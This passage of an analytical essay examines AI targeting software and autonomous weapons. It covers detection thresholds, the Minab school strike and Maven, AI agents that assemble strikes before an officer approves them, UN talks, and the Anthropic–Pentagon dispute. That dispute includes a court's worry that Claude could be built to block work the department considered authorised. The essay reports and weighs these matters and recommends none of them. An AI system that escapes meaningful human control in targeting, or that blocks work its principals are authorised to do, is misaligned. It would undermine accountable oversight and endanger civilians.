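Commanders also learn from past cases, and armies already use software to estimate how many civilians a bomb would kill, so some of the difference is a matter of degree. Someone who judges by results, as Heller does, would want to test whether the commander or the software gets more cases right. Woodcock replies that the laws of war don't regulate results alone. She reads open standards such as "excessive" as requiring a certain quality of human decision, so a machine could reach the same verdicts without meeting the law's requirements. A trial of accuracy wouldn't settle this disagreement about what the law is for. But the disagreement is about whether a strike is lawful, and the choice to refrain comes up only after somebody has decided that the strike would be lawful.

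Her worry about information is more relevant to intelligence analysis. Suppose, for example, that an army wants to bomb an ammunition store in a farmhouse with twelve people inside. Five are plainly civilians. The other seven are men with rifles, in a district where many farmers carry them, and the software gives each man a 60 per cent chance of being a fighter. A fighter's death doesn't count as civilian harm, so the commander needs to know how many of the seven are civilians. On the software's figures, the expected number is 7 × 0.4, or 2.8. If the bomb would kill everyone, the commander should expect 5 + 2.8, or 7.8, civilian deaths.

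Suppose an engineer has set the software to label anyone with more than a 50 per cent chance of being a fighter as a fighter. An officer considering a strike sees seven fighters and five civilians on her screen, and she weighs five civilian deaths carefully and without time pressure. If the software gave each of the seven a 60 per cent chance of being a fighter, and six in ten such men are fighters, it has not miscalculated. But Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so somebody ought to have considered whether 60 per cent was enough. The engineer answered that question when he set the threshold, perhaps without knowing that it was a legal one.

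The threshold can affect whether a commander shows mercy as well as whether a strike is legal. Even if the law would permit the strike at either figure, a commander who accepts five deaths might hold back at eight, but she doesn't know that eight is the better estimate. The software has made her less likely to refrain, although it recommended nothing. She still formally makes the choice, but anyone who thinks a choice requires decent information has as serious an objection here as to a "recommended" label.

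Woodcock also discusses "signatures", patterns of behaviour that armies have treated as signs of a fighter, such as being a man of a certain age who carries a weapon in a particular area. Critics attacked the practice when people applied the signatures themselves. She fears that software trained on historical data could absorb the same assumptions without anyone choosing them, and that its users couldn't easily find out. She thinks commanders need a basic understanding of how a system works, though not mastery of the engineering, along with an explanation of why it produced a given output and a justification for how they used it. In the farmhouse example, knowing about the threshold would be enough, because the commander could then ask for the original percentages.

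### Reasons to hold fire

The officer would often have known less without the software, although so far she has looked worse off with it. Armies record far more video than anyone can watch. A commander who wanted to shell the trench at Huesca would have had a map and perhaps an observer's report, but nobody would have told her about the runner's clothes. Commanders who use long-range weapons usually lack that kind of detail.

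Analysis can also supply reasons not to attack. Software that counts rifles in the farmhouse can count children too, or show that a family arrived last night. An army could also set it to flag details that move people to mercy, such as a target being asleep, undressed or running away. Newer models that describe pictures in ordinary language might include the trousers even if nobody had listed them in advance, which a program with a fixed set of labels couldn't do. Whether the trousers would appear in a summary for a busy headquarters would depend on what the army had asked for.

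Human analysts also leave things out. A tired sergeant watching the runner on a monitor may log only "one messenger" because the form has no space for details such as the runner's trousers. The lawyer Asaf Lubin argues that the law has concentrated on commanders and neglected the intelligence agencies that tell them what they are attacking. He proposes a separate standard for agencies, based on what a reasonable intelligence agency would do. This standard suits software quite well, because a reasonable agency would presumably test its thresholds and keep its databases current whether people or software did the sorting. But Lubin is concerned with intelligence errors that get civilians killed, so an agency could fully meet his standard without ever passing on a reason to spare a lawful target.

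Human analysts and detection programs still differ in two ways. The sergeant saw the man and might have been moved by him, whereas a program can't be. A program also leaves the same thing out of every file, while sergeants vary in what they omit. This makes a program's omission more damaging but also easier to correct, since an engineer can fix it once for everybody.

Uncorrected intelligence errors have also led to disaster without modern AI being involved. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials had mistaken its location for that of a Yugoslav military office. The databases they might have used to catch the mistake didn't have the embassy's current address.

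### The school at Minab

On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). About 260 pupils were at school that Saturday morning, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*. This appears to be the strike Shany discussed in his podcast interview.

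The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By about 2017 it had its own walls and entrances, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. The main database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility.

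Other reports add details that don't fully agree. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that The New York Times found targeting staff had used satellite imagery about seven years old that didn't show the school. This is puzzling because imagery that old would date from about 2019, when the football pitch was already there. Three sources told CNN about repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that senior officials ignored those warnings. If so, the ignored warnings were part of the problem, along with the note in the wrong system.

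Most public information about AI's role comes from unnamed officials who described the Pentagon's internal investigation to reporters. The Pentagon intends to withhold its report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The officials said that the site was entered into Maven with its old classification, and that Maven included it in the list of recommended targets for the first day. Staff had once needed hours to prepare such lists, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes.

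The officials also said that some personnel at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir, Maven's maker, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true if nobody had built such a check. The software would not have malfunctioned, but its users may still have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the target was sound. This differs from the automation bias in most of the experiments, where people followed a wrong answer that the system gave them.

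People made several of the other mistakes. The White House wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to check targets. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one and did not review the site. The review wasn't mandatory, and it is unclear whether it would have caught the error. Hehir, a critic of AI targeting, acknowledges that most of the blame has gone to human error.

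Shany had suggested that probably no one would be legally to blame if an AI system had relied on old maps, but a United Nations fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because the United States attacked while aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a conviction requires. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already argued in March that the United States had not taken all feasible precautions, because it used outdated intelligence.

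All of this is about accuracy. The school was not a lawful target, so nobody who approved the strike was in Orwell's position of choosing whether to spare one. An officer who had seen the football pitch and understood it would have had to stop the attack whether or not she felt any pity. A machine incapable of mercy could have spared the school if its database had been up to date, and even a merciful officer might have approved the strike using the old one. Minab therefore strongly supports checking intelligence, but it does little to show the value of being free to decline a lawful strike.

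Minab is indirect evidence of how details get lost. The analyst's observation could have changed the target's legal status, but it didn't reach the people who approved the strike, even though the law obliged American forces to look for that kind of fact. A detail with no legal weight is even less likely to reach them, because nobody has a duty to record it or pass it on. Minab is a single, severe case, so it can't show how often such details go missing.

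Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence on a target for anything that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told reporters that it had already caught some anomalies. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* presents AI as the intended remedy for the gaps the investigation exposed. That supports the view that analysis software can restrain an army. But a tool that looks for disqualifying facts would, at best, have found the playground. It would not flag a man holding up his trousers, because he was a valid target.

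### When analysis feeds directly into an attack

The distinction between analysis and attack disappears if no human decides whether to act on the analysis. Suppose an army connects its targeting software to a missile battery that fires automatically at any target scoring above 95 per cent. Even if the analysis code is unchanged, the software and the battery together are now an autonomous weapon, and the dignity argument applies to the combination. An inspector couldn't discover this from the software alone and would have to find out what receives its output.

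Hehir imagines a longer chain in which one AI system produces a partly invented intelligence assessment, another turns it into a recommendation, an officer approves it in seconds, and a swarm of autonomous drones carries out the attack. It matters what the officer approved, although her approval looks the same in the log whether it was for an attack on one building or a mission to destroy enemy vehicles in a valley. In the first case, she has a formal choice about the building if she can recall the drones. In the second, the drones choose the vehicles, and nobody decides whether to attack any particular crew.

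Orders with conditions attached are harder to classify. Suppose a commander approves a plan on Monday to strike a missile launcher if it leaves its tunnel. On Thursday, software reports that the launcher has left, and a gun crew fires. The gun crew could have refused, so they had a formal choice. But the commander made the decision three days earlier, the gun crew was following orders, and the software determined that the condition had been met. Armies gave such orders long before they had this software, but a person then had to look at the launcher at the time of the strike to know it was out, and might have noticed that the launcher's crew was trying to surrender or had climbed down to smoke.

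AI agents make such arrangements easier to set up. An officer might tell an agent to deal with the launchers in a district. It could search the stored video, send a drone for a closer look, pick a munition, reserve an aircraft and draft the order before she sees anything. She can still refuse at the end, but by then the aircraft is in the air and the agent has discarded the alternatives, so refusing is harder than it would have been an hour earlier. Asking her to approve every step would give her more chances to stop the process, but also a dozen more prompts to click through.

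Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). With an AI agent, much depends on when the approval comes. If the officer approves only the initial plan and nobody can intervene afterwards, the argument against autonomous weapons applies. If the agent must come back to her once it has found a particular launcher, she has a formal choice about the people in it, but whether that choice is effective depends on what the agent has left out of its report.

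## What rules states and companies apply to each kind of system

Governments and campaigners mostly treat autonomous weapons and decision-support software as separate problems, much as the first view does, but seldom for Shany and Shereshevsky's reason. Official discussions are mainly about whether a weapon can comply with the law and who is responsible for its mistakes, and much less about an officer's freedom to spare somebody she may lawfully kill.

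### Where a duty of human control might come from

No rule in the laws of war expressly requires human control, so Shany and Shereshevsky look first to the Martens clause, which appears in the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare and in Additional Protocol I. For cases the treaties don't settle, the clause refers to "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience". Shany and Shereshevsky argue that the treaties neither clearly allow nor clearly ban autonomous weapons, and that lawyers can fill this gap with the principle of humanity. The principle may require that a person keep the freedom to hold back, since that freedom helps to keep war humane.

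A government that wanted autonomous weapons would probably deny that there is a gap. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found no rule that makes a weapon's legality depend on specific authorisation, so the law's silence could mean that a state may use a weapon. Shany and Shereshevsky also worry that if humanity can be used to create new duties, military lawyers might use "military necessity" in the same way to create new permissions, for instance to attack a militant group's financial assets or to refuse relief operations.

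Shany and Shereshevsky think human rights law offers better support. In combat, the laws of war usually take priority over human rights law, because lawyers prefer the rules made for the situation. The two propose reversing that order only for the dignity of being able to choose, which the laws of war don't cover. Scholars already turn to human rights law for privacy in wartime, because the laws of war barely cover it. Shany and Shereshevsky admit that almost nobody has applied human rights law to targeting decisions and that states may not accept the idea.

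Their main text is the UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36. Its warning about autonomous weapons follows a broader requirement that states consider the right to life whenever they acquire or use weapons and "means or methods of warfare".

The warning is limited to weapons, so it can't cover software that recommends the lorry driver to an officer as a target, but the broader sentence might. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC has argued in another context that AI built into a weapon platform is a "means" of warfare, and that AI which influences how an army uses its weapons is a "method". On that reading, a state would have to consider how targeting software affects the right to life, but could keep using it in the meantime.

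The Martens clause doesn't mention weapons, so its wording doesn't exclude software. But Shany and Shereshevsky's argument is hard to extend to decision-support software because they assume that an officer who can reject a recommendation still has the choice. Someone who requires that choice to be effective could apply their legal reasoning to the officer with forty drivers in her queue.

Human rights law may apply more readily to intelligence analysis than to the strike itself. Shany and Shereshevsky note that human rights law becomes more relevant further from the battlefield, and analysts often work far from the fighting, using phone records, photographs and other personal data. But the law would mainly protect a potential target's privacy, and wouldn't oblige anyone at headquarters to preserve the option of sparing that person.

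### The UN talks after November 2026

States have negotiated over autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains.

Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, the convention's expert group had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), but not on whether the rules would be binding. The conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November and gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument. They may recommend making it a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).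 The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

Khaama Press reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons in a General Assembly committee vote. The General Assembly has moved faster than the talks in Geneva partly because it can pass a resolution by majority vote.

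The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the others. This proposal and the dignity argument would sometimes lead to different results. A gun that fires at people unless its supervisor stops it would presumably fall under the ICRC's ban, while Shany and Shereshevsky would exempt it because the supervisor can intervene. A predictable drone that targets tanks could stay legal within limits, even though it would kill their crews without anyone having the chance to spare them.

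Software that waits for an officer's approval remains outside these talks. The UN General Assembly has addressed military AI as a whole, but in less detail, and adopted resolution 79/239 on it in December 2024. Blanchard and Bruun cite the resolution as evidence of agreement among states that military AI must comply with international law and that people remain responsible for legal decisions. The ICRC, campaigners and academics then wrote to the UN secretary-general about military AI, and some of them raised decision support specifically. Governments also discuss military AI at the REAIM series of international summits, and in 2023 the United States issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. But when Blanchard and Bruun published their study in June 2025, no international forum was working specifically on rules for decision support.

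The two points of agreement are compatible with all three views. Heller could endorse both, since a very accurate system with a responsible commander would satisfy them even if nobody had a chance to show mercy.

### What rules for weapons can lend to software

Blanchard and Bruun think states can draw on a decade of debate about autonomous weapons when writing rules for decision support. In their view, states can start from the same assumption, that people must keep their agency when they attack, meaning the ability to reasonably foresee and control what a weapon does. States could also reuse practical measures such as responsible chains of command, audit trails and procedures for investigating harmful incidents.

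An audit trail would help in the lorry driver's case by recording that an engineer had set the threshold at 80, that the software had ranked the driver third, and that the officer had approved the strike after eleven seconds. If it also recorded which strikes she refused and why, outsiders could begin to measure how much restraint the army exercises. The agency that Blanchard and Bruun describe is less useful for that purpose because it is meant to keep attacks lawful. An officer could foresee and control everything her software did without ever considering sparing anyone.

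Other rules for weapons are poorly suited to decision-support software. The user of an autonomous weapon makes the legal judgements before launching it, so the rules must ensure that those judgements stay valid while it operates. An officer using decision-support software makes them after receiving its advice, so she needs rules on how far she may rely on it. Blanchard and Bruun say that this question has received little attention in the debate over autonomous weapons.

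Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires legal review of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. An autonomous drone plainly needs this review, but Blanchard and Bruun find the duty less clear for decision-support software, especially for a single component such as a ranking program. The ICRC's reading would cover much of this software, but states haven't settled the matter. Shany and Shereshevsky want the state to use the review to justify giving up human choice. But an army could install decision-support software that leaves its officers very little effective choice, and its reviewers might never examine it.

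Blanchard and Bruun describe three courses that states could take:

- They could add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons and draw on the expertise there. But those talks avoid concentrating on any particular technology, and the software has many uses besides targeting, so the discussion could become either very narrow or very superficial.
- They could create a separate process, with time for subjects such as data collection. This would take more money and expertise, and might produce contradictory rules. A Patriot battery, for example, could come under one set of rules in manual mode and another in auto-fire mode.
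- They could leave decision support to general work on military AI. This is flexible but unlikely to produce detailed safeguards.

Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider whether a dedicated process is needed, but they think the similarities and differences between the technologies could justify any of the three courses. The first course looks difficult after the November conference, because the experts have two years to finish an instrument on weapons alone and any government can block an attempt to widen it.

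States could also regulate systems by how armies use them. Blanchard and Bruun warn that decision support becomes a de facto autonomous weapon when an operator has only nominal oversight and passively approves its recommendations. A rule based on this idea would follow the second view, but it would need a test for passive approval, and the approval rate alone isn't enough.

### AI as the "primary basis" for killing

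The campaign group Article 36 proposes a halt to AI-generated targets until states agree on safeguards that prevent AI from serving as "the primary basis for life and death decisions". It also wants people to have a right to keep their personal data out of these systems, and wants states to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm results.

The proposal depends heavily on what "primary" means. If an officer approves a strike on the driver because he scored 96, the software is clearly the main basis for her decision. If instead the software picked him out and she then spent an hour watching the video and reading intercepted messages, her decision rests largely on her own review of the evidence, even though she would never have considered him without the software. A rule about what prompted the decision would forbid both strikes, while a rule about the evidence behind it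 would forbid only the one based on the score.

Article 36 wants to protect "morally engaged human decision-making", which suggests that it favours the rule about evidence. But the interim halt it wants would cover both cases, because AI generated the target in both. Either way, the group is asking for more than a formal choice by a human.

The halt would also address part of the permission argument, because it would slow the search for targets. The permanent rule might not, since an army with enough analysts could have people assess every target independently and still strike all the lawful ones.

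### American and British policy

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on them requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't specify when they must exercise it. According to Shany and Shereshevsky, the United States left open the possibility, in a 2020 submission to the UN talks, of deploying fully autonomous weapons without an operator's express intention.

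Britain's Ministry of Defence took a comparable position in 2022. It said that weapons that identify, select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement", but that people could provide this by setting the system's operating limits. Shany and Shereshevsky think these decisions come too soon. Both policies are closer to Heller's preference for human judgement before the launch.

American commanders have offered reassurance about decision-support systems by saying that humans make the formal choice. Admiral Cooper said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. If accurate, his statement would satisfy the view that a human must formally make the choice, but it doesn't specify how long those humans had to decide or what they saw.

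### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations, the company wanted assurances that nobody would use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The talks failed, and in February 2026 President Trump and Defence Secretary Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. The Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk in March.

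Anthropic refused to support weapons that work without a person, which is almost exactly where the first view draws the line on weapons. Meanwhile, if the press reports about Maven are right, American officers were using Anthropic's model to find and rank targets in Iran. But a company could draw the same line without accepting the human-judgement argument. It might just think its model is too unreliable to fire weapons without a human check, and then its objection would disappear once the model had improved enough.

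The department's demand for "all lawful purposes" partly resembles the concern behind the permission argument. But an army that wants a tool for every lawful purpose can still choose not to do everything the law allows. The department refused to let a supplier make that choice for it. A supplier's restriction is also a weak safeguard, because the army can buy a different model.

The department had relied on two legal grounds, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled against one designation, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

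The majority in Washington thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to block work the department considered authorised. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, but they held that the legal test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the statute does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

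After the September ruling, the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it for Pentagon work. The ruling did not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government, and the California decision against the parallel designation remained in effect. Anthropic said it was considering whether to seek further court review. Both cases concern the government's power over its suppliers, so neither court had to decide whether an army may use a weapon that nobody can call off.

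### Lethality and automation in nine countries

The Martens clause refers to the public conscience, so public opinion is relevant. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people that Ipsos carried out in January 2026, with 1,000 respondents in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". The researchers chose uses that vary in lethality and in how much they leave to the machine.

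| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Analyse satellite images to find enemy supply routes | Recommend safe evacuation routes from current combat information | Control drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identify potential targets for future air strikes | Suggest attack options during combat | Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention |

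In all nine countries, people gave the non-lethal uses higher average ratings than the lethal ones. Among the lethal uses, support was highest for identifying targets and lower for suggesting attacks. The autonomous lethal system had the lowest rating in every country. Moving from a human in the loop to full autonomy also reduced support more when the use was lethal, so the public seems to object most to the combination of lethality and full autonomy.

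Even so, the opposition was mild. The average rating for that system was below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The researchers give the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.) The researchers described a defensive system, and they expect that an offensive one would have met more resistance.

The survey also measured principled opposition to lethal autonomy, using statements such as that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who agreed with these statements were hardly less supportive of the six uses taken together. The standardised coefficient, which allows comparison between different influences on support, was −0.02 for the six uses and −0.17 for the autonomous lethal system alone. Believing that AI benefits society had a much stronger association with support, at 0.63 and 0.74 respectively. Opinions about military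 AI appear to depend more on people's views of AI in general than on their views of lethal autonomy.

These results give the first view some support, because people who object to machines that kill mostly don't object to software that advises. But the results are a poor test of the second view. Respondents to the question about air strikes were told only that AI identifies potential targets, not whether an officer then spends twenty seconds or an hour on each one, and they may well have imagined an hour. They also answered before the war with Iran and the strike on the school at Minab, which could have changed some minds.

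The survey is weak evidence that the public conscience demands human control, even over autonomous weapons, because the average respondent in eight of the nine countries did not find the lethal system inappropriate. None of the six questions was about whether a soldier should be free to spare a lawful target. A follow-up survey could describe the same targeting software to two groups, telling one that the officer has plenty of time and the full video, and the other that the officer has twenty seconds and a score. If support were much lower in the second group, the public would be closer to the critics of decision support than the January figures suggest.
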